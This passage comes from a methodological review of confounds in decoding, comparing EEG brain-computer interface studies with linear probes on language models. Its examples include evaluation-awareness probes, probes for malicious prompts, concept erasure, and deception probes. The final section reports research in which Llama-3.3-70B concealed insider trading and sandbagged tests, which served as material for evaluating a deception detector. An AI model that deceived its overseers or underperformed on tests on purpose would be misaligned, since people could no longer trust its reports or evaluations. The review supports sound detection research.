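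Then they repeated the random-order experiment with six people. False block labels gave accuracies of 5.1% to 11.4%, far below what Li and colleagues had found. They attribute the difference partly to Li and colleagues' sessions, which lasted over 23 minutes with no reported breaks, compared with about 4 minutes in the original study. They argue that a bored viewer produces little besides drift. They also say that Li and colleagues made it easier for a decoder to learn one person's drift by analyzing each person separately. When they analyzed each person separately with their own version of Li and colleagues' network, false labels gave 19.6%, compared with 33.5% for real labels in the block design.

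The reply shows that drift was probably weaker in the original recordings than in Li and colleagues' new ones, but not that the remaining 48.8% came from seeing the pictures. That score used only activity between 55 and 95 Hz, and Palazzo and colleagues argue that such fast activity is unlikely to carry slow drift. But muscle activity was much stronger than brain activity in this range in the paralysis experiments, and the *strength* of fast muscle activity can change slowly. If a viewer's jaw was a little tighter during one block than the next, a decoder could use that difference. The blank-screen test would miss it if the viewer relaxed whenever the screen went blank.

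With random order and correct labels, Palazzo and colleagues' own decoders also performed at chance (2.1% to 3.0%). They think random order suppresses the brain's response to the pictures. If so, the experiment removed the response the decoders were meant to detect along with the confound, and their failure to decode anything proves little.

Members of Li and colleagues' group tried to settle this with far more data. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2020), they showed one man 40,000 pictures in random order over ten sessions, with a pause after every picture and breaks between runs. The usual brain response to a new picture was visible in all 100 runs, so he was evidently watching. Two of five decoders beat chance, with accuracies of 5.0% and 5.1%. The type of network that Spampinato and colleagues had used scored 2.2%. The EEG does seem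 to contain some information about what a person is looking at, but very little that these decoders could use. The runs still lasted 20 minutes and there was only one viewer, so the study doesn't entirely answer Palazzo and colleagues' objection. Still, the critics have the better case, because neither side has come anywhere near 50% with pictures in random order.

### Crossing evaluation with format

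Language-model data sets often resemble the block design because all the examples of a class come from one source. If the tests come from benchmarks and the real requests come from chat logs, a probe can separate the two classes by any difference between the sources.

Devbunova built four sets of prompts to try to separate a prompt's purpose (evaluation or deployment) from its format (benchmark or casual). The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chats. For the deployment prompts in benchmark format, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote some of these messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The casual evaluation prompts were the first turns of dialogues from MuTual, a data set that tests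 reasoning about conversations.

A standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual ShareGPT messages. A second probe was trained on all four sets, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of each set that the probes classified as evaluations at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
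| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The result for the standard probe is convincing. A rewrite in an academic tone without the benchmark layout left the share near zero, so rewriting by a language model doesn't by itself explain the jump from 0% to 94.5%. Some of the rewritten prompts initially contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in. Removing those answers raised the share from 55–70% to 94–95%, so they had been hiding part of the effect of format.

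In the second probe's data, format no longer predicts the label, but origin still predicts it perfectly, because both sets of deployment prompts come from ShareGPT and neither set of evaluation prompts does. A probe that recognized the sort of thing ShareGPT users ask about could produce every number in the last column without detecting anything about being tested. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the context, but its accuracy on held-out prompts can't rule out this alternative, because those prompts come from the same four sources as the training prompts.

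The 100% on MuTual makes this explanation more likely. The MuTual prompts, which Devbunova calls a proxy, are opening remarks from dialogues. They need not contain a task, let alone a sign that anyone is testing a language model. Without such a sign, the probe must have found something else that these remarks share, perhaps that they are addressed to another person and not to an assistant. They are also shorter, and Devbunova matched prompt length only between the benchmark questions and the casual ShareGPT messages.

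Devbunova also tested both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether a model will comply with harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as an evaluation. These prompts are tests, so the result counts against the idea that the second probe detects tests in general. But many of them are worded like user requests, and the model may have had no way to distinguish them from real ones.

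*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) used the same four sets to test how well open models classify the prompts when asked. The best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova probed, scored 0.491, compared with 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. This low score is weak evidence that the probe found information the model has but doesn't express, because the labels count some reasonable answers as wrong, such as classifying the first line of a MuTual dialogue as ordinary conversation.

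Nayan and colleagues have other evidence that a probe can be more robust than a model's answers. When they paraphrased a different set of test-like and deployment-like prompts, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The probe evidently didn't depend on exact wording, but paraphrasing keeps a prompt's subject matter, so a probe that detected only the subject would also have scored well.

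Both classes have to come from the same source so that a probe can't tell them apart by origin. The 16 pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* meet this requirement, but they add words that make the test explicit.

### Edits that change only the confound

Crossing two variables requires four suitable sets of text, which may not exist. The alternative is to take one text, change the confound and leave the target alone. Klein used such confound-only edits to measure how strongly a probe's score depends on a named confound N:

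CF_N = (average change in score when an edit flips N) / (average difference in score between the two target classes)

A change is positive if the score moves in the direction the training correlation predicts. Klein measures the denominator on data in which target and confound are uncorrelated, so that the confound doesn't widen the gap. A CF_N of 0 means that changing the confound has no net effect on the score, and a CF_N of 1 means that it moves the score as far as changing the target would. The earlier score T + 0.5N has a CF_N of 0.5.

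Any edit might move the score a little, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and change neither the target nor the confound. These edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between classes.

The experiment covered four combinations of target and confound in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One combination used restaurant reviews, with the opinion of the service as the target and the opinion of the food as the confound. For each combination, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes, which differed in layer and fitting method, on data where target and confound agreed 90% of the time. The table includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

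| Target | Confound | CF_N, Qwen | CF_N, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment of a product review | First-person words | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Sentiment of a product review | Negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

Two equally accurate probes for telling surgeons from nurses can differ more than fourfold in how strongly they respond to a change of gender. In the restaurant reviews, rewriting the customer's opinion of the food moved Qwen's "service" scores more than halfway to the opposite class, whichever of the equally accurate probes was used. AUROC does not reliably indicate which probe is less sensitive to the confound. Among probes close to the best, its rank correlation with CF_N ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

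Klein then trained the probes on data in which target and confound were uncorrelated, much like training a brain decoder on localizer blocks, where gaze did not predict the label. Using uncorrelated data removed most of the systematic effect. For the best probes, CF_N stayed within 0.08 of zero in every setting except the restaurant reviews, where it reached 0.28 in Qwen.

An average can also be near zero because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In Qwen, the food edits typically moved an individual service score by 0.25 of the gap, up for some reviews and down for others, but the median net shift was only 0.07. The service and food directions overlap heavily in these activations, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so some sensitivity is expected even after balanced training. Part of the 0.25 may reflect the size of the edits, because people rewrote whole passages about the food, whereas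 the placebo edits only swapped words.

In the product reviews, an association that existed only in the training sample was enough to make a probe rely on a confound. Reviewers use first-person words about equally often in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), but they use negation much more in negative ones (64% against 30%). When Klein imposed the same 90% agreement with sentiment on both features in training, the typical CF_N was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Part of this difference arose because negation edits shifted scores slightly in the opposite direction even after balanced training. Measured as an increase over balanced training, the effects were 0.11 to 0.16 for first-person words and 0.09 to 0.11 for negation.

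Researchers can't always balance their data. Klein also tried a confound-erased probe, which needs labels for the confound but no edits. Within each target class, it finds the average difference between examples with and without the confound. It removes those directions from the activations and then fits a logistic regression. On data with 90% agreement, this lowered CF_N as follows:

| Confound | Qwen, ordinary → erased | Gemma, ordinary → erased |
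|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the food | 0.83 → 0.34 | 0.63 → 0.14 |
| Gender | 0.22 → 0.07 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| First-person words | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.10 → 0.04 |
| Negation | 0.04 → 0.00 | 0.03 → 0.00 |

AUROC fell by less than 0.01 in every case, so erasure was worth doing here. But it didn't fully remove the confound, because changing the opinion of the food still moved Qwen's service score by a third of the gap after erasure.

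A researcher can also use the same labels to choose among ordinary probes. Klein picked the probe with the highest AUROC on examples where target and confound disagree, instead of the highest AUROC overall. For the occupation probes in Qwen, this lowered the average CF_N from 0.22 to 0.13 and lowered AUROC by 0.001. For the restaurant reviews, the average CF_N fell only from 0.69 to 0.54, since none of the equally accurate probes had a low CF_N.

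### Removing the keywords

Some developers want to use probes to catch malicious prompts, where the obvious confound is vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, removed the most predictive words from the prompts and retested the probes. Across several language models, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper takes this as evidence that the probes relied on surface features rather than "genuine semantic reasoning".

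The collapse shows that the ranking depended on those words. But if the probe's scores no longer carried any information about the classes, its AUROC would be about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means the ranking is reversed, so changing the sign of the score would give an AUROC above 0.90. The activations still separate the two classes very well along the probe's direction.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a probe computes 3K − L, where K is 1 if a prompt contains an attack keyword and L is 1 if it has some other feature that malicious prompts share. The probe might have learned the negative weight because L helps to cancel noise in K, as the second channel did in Haufe and colleagues' example. Malicious prompts have both features and score 2, while benign prompts have neither and score 0, so the probe ranks them perfectly. When the keywords are removed, malicious prompts score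 −1 and benign ones still score 0, so the AUROC drops to 0. L could be another surface feature or the malicious intent itself.

The probe could also be responding to the gaps left by the deletions if malicious prompts lost more words than benign ones. Deleting the same number of neutral words would be a useful control. Some deletions also make a prompt no longer malicious, such as removing the word "bomb" from a request to build a bomb.

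*The Illusion of Intent* has a second test, without deletions, that compares malicious and benign prompts with the same vocabulary. Standard probes have trouble with these too, but training on such pairs made them substantially more robust in a small pilot study. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues similarly found that probes for harmful requests relied on trigger words and on how instructions were phrased. They also found that the language models were good at judging whether a prompt was safe when asked directly. So the probes probably failed because of what they had learned from their training data, not because the models could not recognize harm.

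### Changing the input and running the model again

Separating the concept from the confound by experiment is the control from brain research that carries over best to language models. Pope and colleagues needed a drug and artificial ventilation to remove one confound, which may also have changed the volunteers' state of mind. Li and colleagues and Palazzo and colleagues couldn't agree on whether random order had hidden the confound or suppressed the response, because a person can see a picture for the first time only once. Researchers can rerun a language model on an edited text without either problem, and can do so for thousands of texts at almost no cost.

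Its main weakness is that it depends on good edits. Both of the language models that checked Klein's edits accepted 93% of the swaps of a surgeon's pronouns and first name, which are easy to make, but only 41% of the restaurant edits. Including the rejected edits raised the range of CF_N for the best Qwen probes from 0.46–0.89 to 0.61–1.15. When Klein planted errors to test the checkers, up to 8% of reversed opinions and up to 18% of changes in the strength of an opinion got past both.

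Some confounds may be impossible to edit cleanly. Klein tried to test probes for toxic comments by replacing mentions of Muslims or gay people with mentions of Christians or straight people, but the checkers accepted only 13% of these replacements. For example, changing "gay" to "straight" in a comment that a baker discriminated against a gay couple changes the claim, and may change how toxic the comment is.

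An edit also tests only the confound that someone thought of. Random order breaks the link between the label and everything that changes over a session, including things nobody has identified, but it protects only against confounds that depend on time. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) examines a data set in which each person saw the same stimuli several times. Researchers had tested their decoders on new responses to stimuli already used in training, so a decoder could do well by recognizing the individual stimulus, even if the order of presentation was random. The paper found 16 publications with this problem and estimates that it inflated their accuracies by 4.46% to 7.42%.

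Language-model researchers can randomize too, when the label is something they can assign. For example, they could toss a coin for each task to decide whether to present it as a test or as a request. The label would then be independent of the task's source, topic and difficulty, even if no one had thought of these as confounds. Devbunova's design doesn't have this protection. Randomizing the tasks would not, however, remove confounds in the words used to present them.

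*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* suggests that a prompt's framing strongly affects the probe direction. It computed directions for the same concept from several framings. Two directions from different framings were much less alike than two from the same framing on separate halves of the tasks, so each framing must have contributed something besides the concept. The choice of framing also determined whether evaluation awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size. Using more tasks could not remove this effect of framing, but averaging over many framings could, even if researchers don't know the confound in each one.

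## Removing the confound by statistics

Sometimes researchers can't rerun the experiment, perhaps because the participants have gone home or because every example of a concept comes from the same data set. They can then try to remove the confound from the recordings they already have.

### Subtracting eye and muscle activity

Ronca and colleagues' formula treats the recording at an electrode as the EEG plus β times the artifact. If electrodes beside the eyes record the artifact, regression gives an estimate of β:

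β̂ = Cov(recording, eye channel) / Var(eye channel)

The researcher then subtracts β̂ times the eye channel from the recording, which also subtracts β̂ times any brain activity in that channel. Suppose a brain signal with a variance of 1 reaches a scalp electrode at full strength and the eye electrode at half strength. An unrelated eye artifact with a variance of 100 reaches the eye electrode at full strength and the scalp electrode at a fifth of its strength. β̂ is then 0.204, while the true β is 0.2. Subtraction removes about 98% of the artifact from the scalp electrode, along with 10% of the brain signal.

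Independent component analysis (ICA) can remove muscle activity, which regression on eye channels doesn't, and it needs no extra electrodes. It treats the recording x as a mixture of unknown sources s, so that x = As, and estimates a matrix W that makes the components Wx as independent of each other as possible. Each component has a filter (a row of W) and a pattern (a column of A), in Haufe and colleagues' sense. Someone decides which components are artifacts, sets them to zero and mixes the rest back together.

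Winkler, Haufe and Tangermann (2011), in *Automatic Classification of Artifactual ICA-Components for Artifact Removal in EEG Signals*, describe how hard it can be to decide which components to discard. Two experts sorted components by their time course, frequency spectrum, filter and pattern. Some components contained both an artifact and brain activity. Discarding all of these would have lost too much brain signal, so the experts discarded only those with little brain activity compared with the artifact, which left some artifact in the recording. The labels were also not very repeatable. When an expert relabeled 690 components two years later, 13.2% of the labels changed.

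The loss of brain signal seems tolerable for a BCI. Winkler and colleagues trained a classifier on the experts' labels and applied it to recordings from 80 people who were imagining movements. They used it to rank components by how likely they were to be artifacts, then removed the likeliest first. The decoder got no worse until fewer than about 12 of the 30 components remained. This also suggests that the decoder hadn't been relying on artifacts, unless the ones it used were in mixed components that weren't removed.

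However, ICA assumes that the sources it separates are independent, and a confound breaks that assumption. Winkler and colleagues call the method promising as long as the experiment does not systematically activate the artifact and the brain signal together. A user who tenses the forehead whenever the target is at the top of the screen activates both together. Mostert and colleagues could not rule out gaze as a confound even after removing eye components.

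### Regressing out a known confound

A language model has no eye channel, but researchers often know the confound's value for every prompt. Neuroscientists have a method for this situation called confound regression. For each voxel or coordinate j, they predict its values X_j from the confound C and keep only what is left over:

X_j = Cβ_j + ε_j

corrected X_j = X_j − Cβ̂_j

*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) tests the method on brain scans of 217 people. The target was gender and the confound was brain size, which alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8, where chance is 0.5.

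Correcting the whole data set for the confound before splitting it into training and test sets often made the decoder score significantly below chance. In simulations with random features, the score fell further as the number of features grew and as the confound became more correlated with the target. With 1,000 features and a confound identical to the target, the decoder got every test example wrong.

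In the extreme case where the confound is identical to the label, regressing it out of the whole data set makes the two classes' averages equal for every feature. Suppose there are ten equal folds with balanced classes, and class A averages d more than class B on some feature across the nine training folds. Class A must then average 9d less than class B in the test fold for the overall difference to be zero. The decoder therefore learns to associate high values with A, although they indicate B in the test fold. With enough features, these reversals combine to make every answer wrong.

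Snoek and colleagues' remedy is to estimate β from the training folds alone and use that estimate to correct both the training and the test data. In the simulations with random features, this brought the score back to chance. On the brain scans, the decoder did worse than without correction but stayed above chance, as one would expect if brain size had contributed to its success. Later studies have adopted the procedure. For example, *Family lexicon* uses it to remove the effect of name length from brain responses to familiar people and places.

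The bias in the uncorrected procedure can make a real signal look like a confound. In 2013, Todd and colleagues regressed reaction times out of brain scans and could no longer decode which of two rules a person was following. Snoek and colleagues suspect that the bias may explain this result. They point out that Woolgar and colleagues, who controlled for reaction time differently, could still decode the rules.

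Discarding examples until the confound no longer predicts the label has the opposite bias, toward scores that are too high. Snoek and colleagues discarded 40% to 46% of their participants this way, and the score went up in many of the analyses. The decoder tended to misclassify the discarded participants, so discarding them removed errors from the test set. In a simulated data set chosen to show the effect clearly, the decoder misclassified 75% of the discarded examples but only 20% of the others. Language-model researchers can often avoid this by writing prompts for the missing combinations of label and confound instead of discarding prompts.

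A statistical correction is itself an estimate and has its own error. *Excess Separability* (2026) used probes to test whether a model had been trained on a benchmark's questions, and subtracted a baseline to remove the effect of surface features. Across re-estimates on different random splits, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the chance distribution used for the significance test. Accounting for this variation raised the one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

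### Erasing a concept from activations

Language-model researchers have developed their own methods for removing a variable from activations, known as concept erasure. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict the variable and then removes the direction of its weights w from every activation h:

h′ = h − w(wᵀh) / ‖w‖²

The classifier's score for h′ is now the same for every example. But a new classifier can usually still predict the variable from h′, so the procedure repeats these steps until new classifiers can't.

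INLP takes so many steps because each step removes w, which is a filter, while the variable shows up in the activations along its pattern, generally a different direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) instead removes the difference between the class means. It reports that a single projection removes the variable about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while changing the rest of the activations less.

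*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. Among the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations. For a variable with two values, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − a · wᵀ(h − μ) / (wᵀa)

where μ is the average activation, a is the difference of means and w = Σ⁻¹a, with Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, LEACE uses the filter to estimate how much of the variable is present and then subtracts that amount of its pattern. Confound regression subtracts the same pattern but scales it by the confound's known value, so it needs a label for every new example, whereas LEACE does not.

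The earlier recording with x₁ = s + c and x₂ = c shows how the methods differ. Suppose the variable to erase is now s:

| Method | Left in channel 1 | Left in channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, after one round | s/2 + c | s/2 + c |
| INLP, after two rounds | 0 | 0 |
| Removing the difference of means | 0 | c |
| LEACE | c | c |

One round of INLP leaves half of s in the recording, and a second round erases the whole recording. LEACE returns exactly what the recording would have been without s.

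The difference is also large in practice. To remove part of speech from the language model BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while LEACE deleted 17. Kumar and colleagues' theorem implies that some of what INLP deletes may belong to other features. The better methods also differ. In the *LEACE* paper, using LEACE to remove part of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while a similar method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24. Much of that extra error presumably comes from damage to other features.

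These guarantees hold for linear classifiers on the data used to compute the edit. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the variable, and a linear one may recover it from new data.

### Erasing a confound that is correlated with the target

So far the variable to erase had nothing to do with anything else in the data. A confound is correlated with the target, and removing it then has a side effect. In the earlier worked example, T and N agree in 90% of cases and the activation is h = (T, 2N) plus noise. When N = 1, the average activation is (0.8, 2), and when N = −1, it is (−0.8, −2). The 0.8 appears because T usually goes along with N. Erasing N means removing the direction (0.8, 2), and the only combination of the two coordinates that survives is

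h₁ − 0.4h₂ = T − 0.8N + noise

This combination is uncorrelated with N, so the erasure has worked as intended. But a probe for T trained on the erased activations now depends on N in the opposite direction, because the N term in the combination has to cancel T's correlation with N.

One can instead erase N within each group of examples that share the same T. With T fixed, flipping N moves the average activation by (0, 4), so the erasure removes the second coordinate and leaves the first unchanged.

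| Correction | Accuracy, all examples | Accuracy where T and N disagree | Shift from flipping N ÷ shift from flipping T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear discriminant) | 92% | 40% | 1.3 |
| N erased over the whole data set | 61% | 95% | −0.8 |
| N erased within each class of T | 84% | 84% | 0 |

Erasing N within each class gives the clean probe, but erasing it over the whole data set gives one that is still confounded and much less accurate. Confound regression has the same problem if N is the only predictor. Its probe is right 62% of the time, also with a ratio of −0.8. Predicting the activations from both T and N, then subtracting only N's part, would avoid this.

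*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the conflict is unavoidable when the target and the confound each take two values and are associated. If a linear classifier can read nothing about the confound from the whole data set, then either the target's two classes no longer differ in their average activations, or a linear classifier can still read the confound within at least one class.

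They tested this on image models, not language models. One task was to detect a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray after erasing information about whether the patient had a chest tube. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A version of LEACE that erases within each diagnosis recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE.

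*LEACE* reports a result for BERT that may have the same cause. After it erased gender from the activations for short biographies, the gap between men and women in how often a classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The gap rose again to 0.158 when the classifier was retrained on the erased activations, apparently because it used the gender information that remained within professions.

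Klein's confound-erased probe removes the confound within each target class, which is probably why accuracy fell so little. But this method needs examples in which the confound varies while the target stays the same. If the two always occur together, there is nothing to remove within a class, and erasing the confound over the whole data set also removes the target.

### Three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B

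Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, applied regression to data of this sort. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, and labeled each question with the kind of reasoning its benchmark is meant to test:

| Benchmark | Label | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive (what follows from the premises) | 4 |
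| ARC-Challenge | Inductive (generalizing from patterns) | 4 |
| αNLI | Abductive (finding the best explanation) | 2 |

A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues then used ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, to predict the activations from three format features: the benchmark a question came from, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. After they subtracted these predictions from the activations, probe accuracy was about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format explains all of the separation between kinds of reasoning.

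But the benchmark and the label are the same variable in this design, so the score had to collapse. Write each activation as

h = R(y) + F(s) + ε

where R(y) is the contribution of the reasoning type y, F(s) is the contribution of the benchmark s, and ε is everything else, averaging zero within each benchmark. Since s always equals y, the average activation for type k is R(k) + F(k). Regression on the benchmark subtracts each benchmark's average, which leaves

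h − R(k) − F(k) = ε

All three classes now have an average of zero, so by the theorem in *LEACE* no linear probe can learn to tell them apart using the data used for the correction. Adding the number of options and the response length to the regression doesn't change this. A weak ridge penalty could leave at most a small trace of the original difference.

Suppose Qwen represented reasoning types perfectly and ignored format, so that F was zero. The regression would leave the same ε, and the probe would again fall to chance. It would also fall to chance if R were zero and the model represented only format. We therefore can't tell from the drop to 33.5% whether the probe had been decoding format or reasoning.

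Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the benchmark may remove genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. That would not fully solve the problem. αNLI is the only benchmark with two options, so removing the option count also removes the average difference between abductive questions and the rest.

The reported 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that sees only the number of options also looks wrong, because it would mean that the number of options doesn't help at all. Questions with two options are always abductive, and for questions with four options, a guess between the other two types is right half the time. The classifier should therefore get 500 of the 750 questions right, or 67%.

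Another of their tests compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases. With several hundred questions, that is about five standard errors above the 33.3% expected by chance, though they treat it as barely above chance. Still, it isn't good evidence of distinct reasoning, because the similarity was computed from the model's own activations, which presumably also reflect each benchmark's subject matter.

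Finally, they steered the model from one reasoning type toward another by adding the difference of means at layer 32, and compared the effect with that of 20 random directions of the same size. The test used at most 15 questions that the model had previously answered wrongly. With the steering vector it got 40.0% of them right, and with random directions 31.7% on average. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the steering vector, which gives

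p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

On 15 questions, the difference is little more than one correct answer, so a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The number of correct answers is also a poor measure of reasoning type. Because the questions are multiple-choice, any disturbance that makes the model choose again will correct some of its answers. A model that switched to another type of reasoning might also still answer wrongly.

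The study does support the narrower conclusion that a probe trained on one benchmark per reasoning type cannot establish that the model represents those types. Testing for such a representation would require benchmarks that each contain several types of reasoning in the same format, which Sahoo and colleagues also recommend.

### Predicting the activations from several properties

Regression can also show when the data can't separate two explanations. The encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability* predicts the activations from several sets of properties at once. A set's unique contribution is the increase in unexplained variance when that set is left out.

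A feature's unique contribution can differ greatly from its decoding score. In the speech model wav2vec2, linear decoders identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet leaving out the phonetic features reduced the encoding probe's performance more than leaving out the speaker. In the top layers of a version trained to recognize speakers, almost all the variance depended on the speaker, although a decoder could still identify speech sounds well above the baseline.

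The same method addresses the objection that probes for grammar may only be detecting words. Grammatical features improved the prediction of BERT's activations even when the encoding probe already had a vector for each word, so vocabulary, as far as those vectors capture it, can't be the whole explanation. But the size of a property's contribution depends on how much detail the researcher uses to describe it. Cutting the word vectors in the wav2vec2 analysis from 100 numbers to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57% of its original size. Comparing one property across models is therefore safer than ranking different properties within a model.

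In the worked example, T uniquely explains 5% of the variance in the activations and N uniquely explains 21%. Another 46% could be attributed to either, because T and N usually agree. If they always agreed, as in Sahoo and colleagues' data, leaving out either one would not reduce the explained variance, but leaving out both would reduce it greatly. That pattern would show that the data cannot separate their contributions. Like conditional probing, though, an encoding probe doesn't show what a particular decoder uses.

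The statistical methods carry over to language models with the same faults. All of them rely on examples where the labels for the concept and the confound differ. If the labels agree in 90% of 750 prompts, only the other 75 prompts can be used to separate the two effects, and if they agree in every prompt, no correction can help.

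## Performance on new data and in deployed systems

In the earlier worked example, the target T and the confound N agree in 90% of examples. They may agree less often in the next data set, while the probe's weights stay the same. The table shows how accurate the three probes from that example would be as the agreement falls:

| Probe direction | T and N agree in 90% | In 50% | In 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
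| Target coordinate only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Linear discriminant | 92% | 69% | 45% |
| Difference of means | 90% | 55% | 21% |

The clean probe outperforms the discriminant once agreement between T and N drops below about 77%. When T and N usually disagree, the difference of means does much worse than guessing because its main cue points to the wrong class.

A test on new data can therefore expose a confound that nobody has thought of, which confound-only edits can't do. But the test works only if the confound and the label are no longer linked in the new data. A score can also drop for other reasons.

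### Keeping whole groups out of training

Many test sets are not independent of the training data, because a random split usually puts examples from every session, person or data set into both. If each session has only one label, a decoder can then score well by using signals specific to the session, as it could when pictures were shown in blocks. A grouped split prevents this by putting each session entirely into training or entirely into testing.

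For language models, the group can be the network itself. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", while playing a guessing game. They made 20 such models, four for each of five words. They then trained linear probes to predict from the activations which word a model had learned, or whether it was the original Qwen. The probes were more than 98% accurate, even when the models were answering unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?"

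Bersia and Gaintseva warn against concluding from this result that a model's secret word stays active while the model does arithmetic, because examples from the same model appeared in both the training and the test data. Fine-tuning presumably leaves a distinct mark on each model's activations, and a probe that recognized the 21 models by these marks would get every word right. There were about 2,100 examples, but only four models for each word.

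A grouped split could train the probe on three models per word and test it on the fourth. Another test in the same paper comes close to this. It trains a probe on one model per word and tests it on models that learned the same words under other training conditions. The probe could still decode the words under many of these conditions, which is better evidence than the 98%. Still, the four models for a word aren't fully independent. Two of them learned to refuse questions about the word, but all four trained on the same kind of hints, so a quirk of the "leaf" hints could have affected all four in similar ways.

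Grouped splits work unchanged on language models and are easier to arrange with them, since researchers can fine-tune more copies of a model. They require at least two groups per label. Sahoo and colleagues had only one benchmark for each kind of reasoning, so they had no second one to hold out. A grouped split also misses any confound that all the groups share. For example, a probe for "this is a test" that trains on two multiple-choice benchmarks and succeeds on a third could still be detecting multiple-choice layout.

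### A later session with a brain-computer interface

In *Performance of a Self-Paced Brain Computer Interface*, Fatourechi, Ward and Birch (2008) tested a BCI that monitors the EEG continuously and detects when a person bends a finger. They trained it on five sessions from each of four people, excluding every stretch with large eye movements. They then tested it on the excluded stretches and on a sixth session, recorded one to six days later, with nothing removed.

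| Test data | Movements detected | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| First five sessions, without large eye movements | 56.2% | 0.1% |
| First five sessions, with large eye movements | 51.8% | 0.4% |
| First five sessions, all data | 52.7% | 0.4% |
| Sixth session, all data | 48.8% | 0.8% |

They consider the losses tolerable. But the BCI makes eight decisions a second, so a false-detection rate of 0.1% produces about one false command every two minutes, and a rate of 0.8% produces nearly four a minute.

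The eye-movement test measures only how much large eye movements disrupt the decoder. It can't show whether the BCI had a confound, because a decoder that has never trained on large eye movements can't have learned to rely on them. The sixth session is more informative, but its average leaves out large differences between participants. One participant's detection rate rose from 50.3% to 62.9%, while another's fell from 61.2% to 39.7%.

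The second participant's false detections also rose, from 0.4% to 1.8%, and many came in the pauses between finger movements. In separate rest sessions, where participants counted how often a ball bounced on a screen, this person's rate stayed below 0.1%. Fatourechi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every example of "no movement" came from the rest sessions. The movement and no-movement examples therefore came from different types of session, and the decoder may have learned partly to distinguish waiting for a cue from counting bounces. Even a carefully held-out set of rest sessions could not have exposed this.

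### Deception probes on new data sets

Some language-model probes transfer well, such as the truth probe that was trained on number comparisons and also worked on translations. Deception probes have a more mixed record. Much of the recent work builds on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. They instructed a language model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it simple factual statements as if it had written them. They trained the probe to classify which instruction the model had received. The same statements followed both instructions, so neither their wording nor their truth could separate the classes.

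They applied this probe to responses in which Llama-3.3-70B played a deceptive character, concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging), and reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. These situations have little in common with the training statements, so the probe had already passed a demanding transfer test.

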